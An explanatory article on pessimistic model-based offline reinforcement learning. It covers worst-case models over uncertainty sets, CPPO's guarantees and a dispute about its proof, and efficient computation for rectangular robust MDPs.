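# Finding the worst-case model in pessimistic model-based reinforcement learning

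## What is pessimistic model-based reinforcement learning, and why does it search for a worst-case model?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make sequences of decisions that earn a high total reward. It usually learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead has to find a good way of acting from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results, such as a robot's logs or a hospital's treatment records, with no further contact with the environment. Pessimistic model-based reinforcement learning is one approach to this problem. The agent uses the data to learn models of how the environment might work, keeps every model that fits the data reasonably well, and chooses the way of acting that does best under the least favourable of them. The hard part is finding this worst-case model.

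### Policies, models and values

At each step the environment is in some state s (for a robot, the positions and speeds of its joints). The agent takes an action a, receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A transition model, or "model" for short, gives the probabilities of each next state and reward after an action in a state. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The value of a policy π under a model M is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

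V(π, M) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy's value depends on the model used to calculate it, but only its value in the real environment ultimately matters, and the agent cannot measure that value.

The standard way to learn a model is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. With few states and actions, this amounts to counting. If an action led to a certain state 60 times in 100, the fitted probability is 0.6. With continuous states, a neural network replaces the counts and typically outputs a bell curve over the next state and reward. The agent then trains its policy on runs simulated with the model, called rollouts.

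Simulated runs are useful because they can contain states and actions that the dataset lacks, which lets the policy improve on the behaviour that produced the data. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found in *MOPO* that even a model-based algorithm designed for online use, without special precautions, did far better on offline tasks than a standard algorithm that learns without a model.

### Model exploitation

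A learned model tends to be accurate where data is plentiful and can be badly wrong elsewhere. Optimisation makes these errors more harmful, because training compares many candidate policies inside the model, and the highest-scoring ones are disproportionately those whose value the model overstates. Scoring well in a learned model by using its errors is called model exploitation. An online learner would try such a policy, fail, and add the failure to its data. Offline, as Yu and colleagues point out, no new data arrives to correct the mistake. *MOReL*, by Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, describes the typical result as a model that overestimates rewards in unfamiliar regions and a policy that seeks out those regions.

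A choice between two actions shows the effect. Action A succeeded 60 times in 100 tries and action B succeeded 3 times in 3. Maximum likelihood gives A a success rate of 0.60 and B a rate of 1.00, so an agent that treats the fitted model as correct picks B. But an action that works only half of the time produces three straight successes one time in eight. In a dataset with dozens of rarely tried actions, a few will look perfect by luck, and a naive optimiser will select them.

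Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, puts a margin on each estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the observed rate after n independent tries. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) the numbers are these:

| Action | Tries | Fitted rate | Margin | Lowest plausible rate | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
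| B | 3 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

A pessimistic agent compares the lowest plausible rates and picks A. It would switch to B only after seven successes in seven tries, which would raise B's lowest plausible rate to 0.49.

An online learner often does the opposite and compares the highest plausible rates. It tries B and soon finds out whether B is good. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that optimism helps when the agent can collect data about the action it has overrated, which it cannot do offline.

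Pessimism can make the agent avoid B even when B is the better action. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) studied a more extreme case in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their dataset covers one arm of a two-armed bandit, with a success rate of 0.5, and contains nothing about the other. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always stays on the known arm. A Bayesian agent, which maximises its average value over the plausible models, briefly tries the unknown arm at deployment and then commits to one arm. It loses a little if the unknown arm is worse and gains a lot if it is better. This is a good argument against pessimism when a failed try does little harm and the agent can repeat the task, but a much weaker one when a single bad action can wreck the robot.

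### The max-min objective

The general form of the pessimistic rule replaces the two intervals with an uncertainty set U, the set of all models that the agent treats as plausible. (Papers also call it an ambiguity set or a version space.) The agent then solves

maximise over policies π: the minimum, over models M in U, of V(π, M).

*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) brought this objective to offline learning with general classes of models. In one version, U contains every model that stays close to the maximum-likelihood model on the dataset. Closeness is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. The square of this distance, averaged over the states and actions in the data, must not exceed a small constant ξ. This constraint doesn't restrict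 a model's predictions for states and actions missing from the data, so the minimum can assume the worst there. If the real environment belongs to U, the policy's real value cannot fall below its worst-case value, and the formal guarantees are based on this fact.

The objective takes the minimum over possible models, not over the random outcomes within a model. In the example, action A still succeeds 46% of the time under the worst-case model, and the agent still judges it by its average result. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) describes the objective as averse to the agent's lack of knowledge about the environment and neutral towards the environment's inherent randomness.

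The objective contains one optimisation inside another. The inner problem is to find the worst-case model for a fixed policy, and the outer problem is to improve the policy. With two actions and a single step, the inner problem is trivial because the worst case is the lower end of each interval. Over many steps, solving it requires a lot of computation for three reasons.

U contains a continuum of models, so no program can list them all and check each one. Even for a single action with two outcomes, every success rate from 0.46 to 0.74 is a candidate, and a task with thousands of states has such a range for every state and action.

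The worst-case model also depends on the policy. A different policy visits different states, which changes where a model error would do the most harm, so the search must be repeated each time the policy improves. In *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022) argue that finding the exact worst-case model for every policy takes too much computation, and warn that careless approximations can make the policy updates oscillate.

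Finding the worst-case model is also difficult because a policy's value is not a convex function of the model. Suppose a task pays 1 if two steps in a row succeed, with probabilities p and q, so that its value, ignoring discounting, is p × q. The model with p = 1 and q = 0 and the model with p = 0 and q = 1 both give a value of 0, but the model halfway between them gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A convex function is never higher at the midpoint than the average of its two ends, which here is 0. Without convexity, a search that only moves to models with lower values can stop at one that is worse than all its neighbours but not the worst in the set. Wang and colleagues note that the whole max-min problem is NP-hard for uncertainty sets with no special structure, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows.

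In *RAMBO-RL*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) identify the lack of a clear way to find the worst-case model as the main obstacle to using Uehara and Sun's formulation. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) likewise describes the formulation as having strong guarantees but no ready-made practical algorithm.

### Avoiding the search with penalties

Several well-known pessimistic methods make one fixed correction to the learned model or to the value estimates and then run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, instead of searching for a worst-case model.

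MOPO, the method of Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is an upper bound on the model's error after action a in state s, and λ is a weight. The gap between a policy's value in the learned model and its value in the real environment is exactly γ times a discounted sum of the model's errors in the value of the next state, taken over the states and actions that the policy meets in the model. No next state can be worth more than r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward, so λ = γ r_max/(1 − γ) is always large enough to make the penalised value a lower bound on the real one. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so even an error bound of 0.01 cancels almost the whole reward of a step.

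MOReL, from Kidambi and colleagues, trains several networks (an ensemble) on the same data from different random starting points. It marks a state-action pair as unknown when the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold. In the modified model, every unknown pair leads to a halting state that has a large negative reward and that the policy cannot leave. MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

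Yu, Kumar and colleagues' *COMBO* leaves the rewards unchanged. While training its estimate of each action's value, it lowers the estimate for states and actions from simulated runs and raises it for those from the dataset. It does not require a measure of the model's error.

How much these methods differ from the max-min objective depends partly on definitions. Ni and colleagues group them with it, as methods that use a different uncertainty set or a softer form of robustness, while Rigter and colleagues stress that MOPO and MOReL change only the rewards, not the transitions. The difference matters in practice because MOPO lowers the reward according to how wrong the model may be, regardless of where the error would lead. If every plausible next state is equally good, a worst-case model cannot lower the value, but MOPO still applies its penalty.

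The usual argument for the search is that MOPO and MOReL depend on their uncertainty estimates, and neural networks estimate their own errors poorly. MOPO's theory assumes an uncertainty estimate u that never understates the error, but its implementation uses a heuristic, the largest variance that any network in the ensemble predicts. Yu, Kumar and colleagues compared that heuristic with the true error on two tasks that the data did not show directly. In one, a simulated cheetah had to jump when its data came from running, and in the other, a simulated ant had to run at an angle. The heuristic did not predict the error accurately in either task.

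Broader measurements are more mixed. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) tested several heuristics for estimating model error on two simulated robots. The standard deviation of an ensemble had a rank correlation with true error of about 0.8 on both robots when the models predicted data from unfamiliar policies. On runs of policies that had exploited the model, which is where a penalty has to work, the correlation was 0.79 for one robot but only 0.61 for the other. Some other heuristics had correlations close to zero.

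An uncertainty estimate can also rank a model's errors well but understate their size. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) examined a released model of a four-legged robot and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between estimated uncertainty and actual error over 100 simulated steps. However, only 4.6% of the errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the 68% expected from a well-calibrated estimate. A larger λ can correct an estimate that is too small by a constant factor, but here the shortfall grew with the length of the run. Singh studied one robot and one dataset and trained no policy, so how much this would harm a policy remains unknown.

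Ensembles are less reliable for models that learn from camera images. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that in one common type, simulated runs drift back towards familiar states, so the ensemble agrees even as the runs diverge from what would really happen. These results support using ensembles to find where a model is inaccurate when the state is a short list of physical measurements, but give little reason to trust the size of the ensembles' uncertainty estimates. A worst-case search doesn't need an uncertainty estimate for each state and action, but it does need ξ, the size of the uncertainty set. If ξ is too small, the real environment falls outside the set and the protection is lost.

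### Limited data and changed environments

Papers often use the word "robust" for two aims without distinguishing them. The first is to protect against estimation error when the data comes from the environment where the policy will act, but there is too little of it. The second is to protect against an environment that differs at deployment, as when a robot learns from simulated data and then works in a real factory. The same max-min formula can serve both aims, and Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL*, deliberately apply tools made for changed environments to the problem of limited data.

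More data reduces only the estimation error. After 10,000 tries of action A with 60% successes, the Hoeffding margin is 0.014, down from 0.14 after 100 tries. If the success rate could also drop by 0.10 at deployment, no amount of data from the old environment reduces that 0.10. An agent guarding against both after 100 tries has to subtract the margin and the possible drop, which leaves 0.60 − 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.36.

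*Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) builds its method on this separation. For each model that fits the data, the agent finds the worst case over the ways the environment might change, and it then takes the worst case over those models. Combining the two worst cases takes some care because the usual penalty for sparse data no longer applies once the transitions may shift, as *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) shows.

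Ensemble disagreement can miss a change in the environment. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) made the floor slippery partway through a simulated pushing task. The model's one-step error nearly tripled, while the disagreement among its networks fell by about a quarter. Most pessimistic offline methods, including Rigter and colleagues' RAMBO, assume that their data comes from the true environment. If the environment changes, their guarantees no longer hold, however large the dataset, unless the designer widens the uncertainty set to allow for the change.

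## What would an exact solution guarantee, and how much data would it need?

If a computer could solve the max-min problem exactly, the agent would always find the true worst-case model and the best policy against it. Uehara and Sun proved that, in this case, their method, Constrained Pessimistic Policy Optimization (CPPO), learns a policy that does nearly as well as any other policy whose typical situations appear often enough in the data. The proof works for any environment that is among the candidate models.

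### The set of plausible models

CPPO starts from a class of candidate models and keeps those whose average squared distance from the fitted model, over the states and actions in the data, is within the limit ξ described earlier. Because the limit applies to the average, a model can differ more from the fitted model at some of these states and actions if it differs less at others.

In the two-action example, the dataset has 103 tries, 100 of action A and 3 of action B. When an action can only succeed or fail, the total variation distance between two models is the difference between their success rates. With ξ = 0.0179, the budget allows the squared differences over all 103 tries to add up to about 1.84. Lowering A's rate from 0.60 to 0.46 uses the whole budget, because the change counts once for each of A's 100 tries. B's rate can fall much further, from 1.00 to 0.22, before it uses the whole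 budget, because B has only three tries. These are the same lowest rates that Hoeffding's inequality gave, but here no single model can have both. If a task needs both actions to work, the worst-case model has to divide the budget between them. This is less pessimistic than assuming the worst about each action separately, but the shared budget also makes the worst-case model harder to find.

A second version, CPPO-LR, keeps every candidate whose average log-likelihood on the dataset is within a constant ζ of the best candidate's. It only needs the probability each candidate assigns to the recorded transitions, which is usually easier to calculate than the distance between two whole distributions.

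### Why pessimism limits the loss

Let M\* be the real environment and V̂(π) the worst-case value of a policy π over the uncertainty set U. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest worst-case value, which is the one CPPO returns, and let π\* be any policy to compare it with. The central argument takes three lines:

1. M\* is in U, so V̂(π̂) ≤ V(π̂, M\*).
2. π̂ has the highest worst-case value, so V̂(π\*) ≤ V̂(π̂).
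3. Therefore V(π\*, M\*) − V(π̂, M\*) ≤ V(π\*, M\*) − V̂(π\*).

The left side of the last line is the loss from using π̂ instead of π\*. The right side is how much the worst case understates the value of π\*. If π\* has a true value of 80 and a worst-case value of 70, then π̂ has a true value of at least 70.

The right side doesn't contain π̂, so a pessimistic agent only needs an accurate value for one good policy. Badly underrating the others doesn't make it do any worse relative to that policy. An agent that trusts its fitted model needs accurate values for every policy it might choose, because it could pick a bad policy that the model overrates.

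### How the loss shrinks with more data

The proof must still bound how far the worst case can understate the value of π\*. On the dataset, every model in U is close to the fitted model, and so is the real environment, so every model in U is also close to the real environment. Uehara and Sun extend this from the dataset to the distribution that produced it, and then to the situations that π\* visits. Finally, they convert prediction errors into an error in value. An error at one step can change the value of what follows by up to 1/(1 − γ), and errors can occur at every step, which adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

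The result is their Theorem 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every comparison policy π\*,

V(π\*, M\*) − V(π̂, M\*) ≤ c / (1 − γ)² · √( C · ln(c′K/δ) / n )

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of recorded transitions. The proof treats their states and actions as independent draws from a fixed distribution.
- K is the number of candidate models in the class, before the data rule any out.
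- C is the coverage coefficient, which measures how poorly the data cover the situations that π\* visits.
- γ is the discount factor, with the reward at each step between 0 and 1.
- δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.
- c and c′ are constants that do not depend on the problem. Uehara and Sun do not give their values.

The theorem also fixes the size of the set at ξ = c₁ ln(c′K/δ)/n, where c₁ is another unspecified constant. CPPO-LR has the same guarantee with ζ in place of ξ.

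The table shows how the bound responds to changes in one quantity at a time, with c′ = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Change | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|
| Four times as many transitions | Falls by half |
| Coverage coefficient four times as large | Doubles |
| Candidate models increase from a million to a trillion | Rises by about 35% |
| γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 | Rises a hundredfold |

The size of the class has little effect on the bound because it enters through a logarithm. The discount factor has a large effect, but part of this is only a change of scale, since the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), rises from 10 to 100 in the last row. Even relative to that maximum, the bound becomes ten times as large, and offsetting the increase takes a hundred times as much data.

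For a task with finite numbers of states |S| and actions |A|, the class can contain every possible transition model. That class is infinite, but the bound remains finite:

V(π\*, M\*) − V(π̂, M\*) ≤ c / (1 − γ)² · √( C · |S|² |A| · ln(c′n|S||A|/δ) / n )

Quadrupling the data again roughly halves the bound, apart from a small increase in the logarithm. If the number of states doubles and C stays the same, the agent needs about four times as much data to get the same bound.

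These formulas describe how the loss scales, but they are far too loose for planning a dataset. For example, with 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, C = 10 and the unknown constants set to 1, the formula requires about 140 billion transitions to guarantee a loss of at most 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible value. Counting outcomes would give good estimates for a problem this small with far less data.

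Later work shows that much of the dependence on the length of the task comes from the analysis. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, studied the same kind of pessimistic planning in tasks with a fixed number of steps and a total reward between 0 and 1. For a finite class, their bound is of order

√( C · Var · ln(K/δ) / T ) + C · ln(K/δ) / T

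where T is the number of recorded runs and Var is the variance of the comparison policy's total reward. The number of steps does not appear, although a longer run also supplies more transitions. If the environment is deterministic, only the second term remains, and fourfold data cuts the bound to a quarter. With a million candidate models, C = 10, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 runs, and again ignoring constants, the bound is about 0.08 at the highest possible variance and 0.017 in a deterministic environment. The agent does not need to know in advance that the environment is deterministic.

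### What the data must cover

A candidate model's error on a set of states and actions is its average squared distance from the real environment there. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all candidates in the class, of a model's error on the states and actions that π\* visits to its error on the data. If C is 20, a model's error can be 20 times as large where π\* goes as it is on the data.

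C is at most the highest ratio between how often π\* visits a state-action pair and how often that pair occurs in the data. If π\* spends 20% of its time in a pair that makes up 1% of the data, this ratio is at least 20. If π\* visits a pair that never occurs in the data, the ratio is infinite.

The class of models can keep C finite even then. Suppose a robot's data come from one half of a room, and every candidate model assumes the same floor friction throughout. A model with the wrong friction makes equal errors in both halves, so data from one half are enough to reject it, and C is about 1. If the candidates allow a different friction in each half, some of them are right about the recorded half but wrong about the other, and C is infinite for any policy that crosses the room.

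Uehara and Sun work out several such cases. In one, the state consists of many variables, each of which depends on only a few others. For example, there might be 20 on/off variables and 4 actions, with each variable's next value depending on the action and two current variables. There are about a million states, and no realistic dataset covers them all. But for each variable, the data only need to contain the 16 combinations of two current values and an action. With a separate error limit for each variable, the factor |S|²|A| in the bound, about 4.4 trillion, becomes 12,800. The designer must know which variables influence which.

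The guarantee holds for all comparison policies at once, including those that use the whole history of the run to choose actions. The agent therefore doesn't need information about which good policies the data cover. Earlier guarantees for fitted Q-iteration, a standard method that learns action values without a model, required the data to cover every policy. They also required an extra condition on the functions that represent those values, and making the functions more flexible can violate that condition.

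### The true model must be in the class

CPPO avoids that condition by assuming that the class of candidate models contains the real environment. Uehara and Sun acknowledge that this is usually stronger than the corresponding assumption for model-free methods, which only need to represent values correctly.

In a small task with finitely many states, the assumption holds because the class contains every transition model. It may fail in a robot task. Suppose a gripper either holds an object or drops it, and every candidate model predicts the object's next position with a single bell curve. No candidate can represent two separate outcomes, so the real environment is outside the class. The first line of the proof then fails, and the worst-case value may be higher than the real one. We can use the data to detect a poor fit in the situations they cover, but not to confirm that the class is adequate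 elsewhere.

A larger class is more likely to contain the real environment, but it weakens the guarantee slightly by raising K. It can also raise C, which may weaken the guarantee a lot, as the floor example shows.

Neural networks have continuous parameters, so K is infinite. For CPPO-LR, Uehara and Sun replace K with a bracketing number, the number of narrow bands, each bounded by an upper and a lower function, needed to contain every model in the class. The width of the bands depends on the volume of the state space, so the theorem requires that volume to be finite. A network that predicts a bell curve over an unbounded space doesn't meet this requirement without some modification.

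### The dispute over the likelihood version

*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Venugopal and Schneider, 2025) states in a footnote, without explaining why, that two lemmas behind CPPO-LR are incorrect. Lemma 7 is the claim that no candidate can fit the data much better than the real environment does, which ensures that the real environment is in the set. Lemma 6 is the claim that any candidate that fits the data almost as well as the real environment is also close to it on average.

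For a finite class of K candidates, the conclusion of Lemma 7 is easy to check. Each candidate has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability it gives to the recorded outcomes divided by the probability the real environment gives to them. When the data come from the real environment, this ratio has an expected value of at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds K/δ with probability at most δ/K. Summed over all K candidates, the probability that any ratio exceeds K/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's total log-likelihood exceeds the real environment's by more than ln(K/δ). With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, that limit is 16.8, however large the dataset is.

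The finite version of Lemma 6 relies on an inequality that Chen and colleagues use in their own proof, so any error is more likely to be in the extension to infinite classes. The written proof of that extension contains slips. One line bounds the distance between an upper function and the real environment, but the argument needs the distance between the upper function and the model it encloses. The proof also treats the upper functions as probability distributions, although their total can slightly exceed 1. Correcting for this changes the constants and adds a term of order 1/n, but the rate stays the same. The objection therefore justifies a careful reading of the published proof but gives little reason to doubt the method. The later bound by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in a paper that Sun co-wrote before the objection appeared, also supports pessimistic planning over a set defined by likelihood.

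Chen and colleagues offer a replacement theorem for a slightly different set. They compare log-likelihoods on outcomes that the fitted model predicts, instead of the recorded ones, and keep every model whose average shortfall is at most ε. If the real environment is in this set with probability at least 1 − δ/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ

V(π\*, M\*) − V(π̂, M\*) ≤ √C / (1 − γ)² · √( 4ε + c(√(L/n) + L/n) )

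where L = ln(2|U|/δ) and |U| is the number of models in the set. (The set itself depends on the data, so it is safer to count the whole class.)

This bound shrinks more slowly than the original. With a large dataset, √(L/n) is the largest term under the outer root, so the bound falls as n^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for the original. The difference comes from one step, in which Chen and colleagues bound the variance of a model's squared error by 1, while Uehara and Sun use the fact that the variance is small whenever the average squared error is small. Using that fact would restore the faster rate for Chen and colleagues' set.

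Chen and colleagues also calculate how large ε must be. For a finite task, it is roughly proportional to the number of distinct state-action pairs in the data divided by n, so it shrinks as the same pairs are recorded repeatedly. For continuous tasks with bell-curve predictions, they multiply this ratio by the square of the number of state dimensions, and the formula applies when the number of records of every pair grows without limit. But a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the number of distinct pairs is about n, the ratio stays near 1, and ε does not shrink. This part of the theory therefore gives little support for the continuous control tasks on which Chen and colleagues test their algorithm.

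### Guarantees for changed environments

All of these bounds assume that the policy will act in the environment that produced the data. P²MPO, the doubly pessimistic method of Blanchet and colleagues, removes this assumption. Let Φ(M) be the set of environments that M might turn into at deployment. The agent solves

maximise over policies π: the minimum over M in U, and over M′ in Φ(M), of V(π, M′).

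The three-line proof still works if "value" means a policy's value after the worst allowed change. The learned policy then does at least nearly as well as any policy whose value after such a change the agent can estimate well. But the data must cover the situations that a good policy would meet in the changed environments as well as in the original one, a stricter condition that Blanchet and colleagues call robust partial coverage. If a robot would slide into a corner on a slippery floor, the agent needs data from that corner, even if the robot would never go there on a dry floor.

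An earlier method by Shi and Chi (2022) handles the same problem for finite numbers of states and actions. It runs a robust form of value iteration, which computes values by working backwards from later steps, and subtracts a larger penalty for state-action pairs with fewer records. Shi and Chi describe its data requirement as near-optimal because they prove a lower limit on the data any method needs, and theirs matches that limit up to factors that depend on the length of the task, for a range of sizes of the possible change. Blanchet and colleagues point out that the method relies on counting visits to each state and on a particular form of Φ. Counts are of no use when states rarely repeat. P²MPO accepts any sufficiently accurate procedure for estimating the model, but it leaves a harder optimisation problem, with two minimisations inside the maximisation.

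### An agent that can ask for help

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) replaces the fixed dataset with a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world and updates the probabilities as it acts. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, then plans for the worst of them. At any step it may let the mentor act instead.

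Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. This second guarantee is valuable in high-stakes settings, where nobody can list every possible disaster in advance. The mentor serves the same purpose as coverage in CPPO, because the agent sees what happens when someone competent acts. But the agent is idealised and assumes unlimited computing power, and the proofs provide no practical way to build it.

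### What happens when the search is only approximate

CPPO also lacks a practical algorithm. Uehara and Sun suggest approximate planning methods from earlier research, but leave open whether the guarantee would still hold. Chen and colleagues note that their guarantee requires the problem to be "well solved".

The three-line proof shows what an imperfect search costs. Suppose the search returns a model in U that gives the learned policy a value η above its true minimum. The agent's estimate is then no longer a lower bound, and the policy's real value may be as much as η below it. If the agent reports 62 and the true minimum is 55, the real environment may deliver only 55. The possible loss against π\* also grows by η:

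V(π\*, M\*) − V(π̂, M\*) ≤ V(π\*, M\*) − V̂(π\*) + η

If the search for the best policy also stops short of the optimum, that shortfall adds to the right side too.

More data may not reduce η. If the statistical part of the bound is 8 and η is 3, the total is 11. Four times as much data lowers the total to 7 and sixteen times lowers it to 5, but it cannot fall below 3 unless the search improves. If the data cover a policy well, all the models in U eventually give it similar values, so the search error can't be large. But if the policy reaches states or actions outside the data, the models can disagree widely however many transitions of the same kind the agent collects.

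Policy optimisation makes this worse. The bound depends only on the search error for the policy the agent finally chooses, but the agent is more likely to choose a policy whose worst-case model is hard to find, because that policy's score stays too high. This is another form of model exploitation, caused here by failures of the search. The agent also cannot measure η directly, because that would require knowing the true minimum.

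An approximate method can also underestimate the true minimum if it enforces the limit on U loosely, because the search may then return a model outside the set. The estimate is still a valid lower bound, but the agent may reject a good policy because of a model that the data had ruled out.

Uehara and Sun also propose PS-PO, a method that avoids the search. It repeatedly draws a random model from the posterior distribution, which gives each model's probability in light of the data, and improves the policy slightly in that model. The sampled models make similar predictions where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere, so the policy cannot easily exploit any one model's errors. The guarantee depends on data and coverage in the same way, but has an additional term that vanishes as the number of policy updates grows. However, it limits only the average loss over environments drawn from the agent's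 prior beliefs, so the loss in a particular environment may be much larger. It also assumes exact sampling from the posterior, which is itself impractical for large neural networks.

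## When can the worst-case model be computed efficiently?

An agent can find the worst-case model exactly and fairly efficiently when the uncertainty set constrains the model separately at each state. The search then splits into many small problems, one for each state or each state-action pair. The search can be much harder if the constraints link states, as CPPO's do.

Most of this theory comes from operations research, where the max-min problem is called a robust Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a task in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Researchers have studied the robust version since 1973, mostly for tasks with finite numbers of states and actions. In this problem, an imagined opponent picks a model from the uncertainty set to make the policy's value as low as possible.

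### Rectangular sets

An uncertainty set is rectangular if the opponent's choice in one place never limits the choice in another. The name comes from geometry. In a rectangle, x can take any value in its range whatever y is, which isn't true in a circle. There are two main kinds:

- In a state-action rectangular set, the opponent picks the next-state probabilities separately for each action in each state. Iyengar, and at about the same time Nilim and El Ghaoui, developed the theory of these sets in 2005.
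- In a state-rectangular set, the opponent picks separately for each state, but the set may link the actions within a state. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem analysed these sets in 2013.

Suppose a switch turns on a lamp in one of its two positions, and the agent doesn't know which. If "up" works with probability p, then "down" works with probability 1 − p. A state-rectangular set can keep this link while p ranges from 0 to 1. If the agent always chooses "up", the opponent sets p to 0 and the agent always fails. If the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, it succeeds half of the time whatever p is. A state-action rectangular set doesn't keep the link, so the opponent can make both positions fail, and the worst-case success rate is 0 for every policy.

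The example shows why the best policy for a state-rectangular set may have to choose actions at random, whereas a state-action rectangular set always has a best policy that is deterministic. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020) presents state-rectangular sets as a way to reduce the extra pessimism while keeping the computation manageable.

Rectangularity also makes the worst case easy to compute in the earlier non-convex example, where the agent gets a reward of 1 if two steps succeed and the value is p × q. Suppose p can range from 0.5 to 0.9 and q from 0.6 to 0.9, independently. A lower q is worse for the agent whatever p is, so the opponent sets q to 0.6 and then p to 0.5, which gives a value of 0.30. The value is still not a convex function of the model, but the opponent can minimize each probability separately.

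### The robust Bellman update

To calculate a policy's value in one known model, a standard method starts with a guess v(s) for the value of each state and improves the guesses by looking one step ahead. The robust Bellman update adds a minimum to this step. For a state-action rectangular set it is

new v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · [ r(s, a) + γ · min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) v(s′) ]

where U(s, a) is the set of plausible next-state distributions after action a in state s, and the last sum runs over the next states s′. For a state-rectangular set, a single minimum covers all the actions in a state. Inside the minimum, the values v(s′) are fixed numbers, so the expression is linear in the probabilities. If U(s, a) is convex, the opponent has a small convex problem to solve, with no false minima.

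Robust value iteration repeats this update for all states until the values converge. They always converge because the update is a contraction, which means it brings any two sets of guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most 8 in every state, and γ is 0.9. Under any one model, the average next-state values differ by at most 8, and discounting reduces this to 7.2. Taking the minimum over models can't increase this difference, because the model that gives the lowest result for one guess gives a result at most 7.2 higher for the other. Reducing the initial error a thousandfold therefore takes at most 66 sweeps over the states with γ = 0.9, and 688 with γ = 0.99.

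The contraction alone doesn't show that the final values belong to a model in the set. Rectangularity matters here because it allows the opponent to combine the minimising distributions from all the states into one model. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) treats the search as an ordinary decision process in which the opponent is the agent and each "action" is a choice of next-state distribution. A single model is therefore the worst for every starting state, even if the set isn't convex.

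The agent can also make η, the search error from the previous section, as small as it likes by running more sweeps, which bring its guesses closer to their final values. Grand-Clément shows that if the guesses are within ε of those values, the model that minimises the next update has a value within 2γε/(1 − γ) of the true minimum, or 198ε when γ = 0.99. If rewards are never negative, the agent can also start from v = 0. The guesses then rise towards the worst-case values from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate, which is safer than an overestimate.

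To find the best policy, the agent replaces the average over actions with a maximum over actions or, for a state-rectangular set, over action probabilities. A state-rectangular set has to be convex, because otherwise a policy with memory may do better than the one the update finds. If p in the lamp example can only be 0 or 1, for instance, the agent can try the switch once and remember how it works.

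### Solving a single update

Suppose an action leads to three states with values 10, 5 and 0, and the fitted probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the expected next-state value is 6.5. Let U(s, a) be an L1 ball of radius 0.4, which contains every distribution whose absolute differences from the fitted probabilities add up to at most 0.4. Any probability moved between states counts twice toward this sum, once where it is removed and once where it is added, so the opponent can move at most 0.2 in total. Moving 0.2 from the best state to the worst gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the expected value falls to 4.5.

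With a radius of 1.2, the opponent could move 0.6 of the probability. It would take 0.5 from the best state, emptying it, and 0.1 from the middle state. The probabilities would then be 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and the expected value would be 1. This rule always finds the exact minimum for L1 balls.

An L∞ ball instead limits the change in each probability separately. The solver sorts the next states by value, then raises the probability of the worst state and lowers that of the best. When one of them reaches its limit, the solver moves on to the next state in the order. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes about n log n steps for n next states, while a general linear programming solver takes about n^3.5 steps multiplied by the number of bits in the input. With 1,000 next states, that is about 10,000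 steps compared with more than 30 billion.

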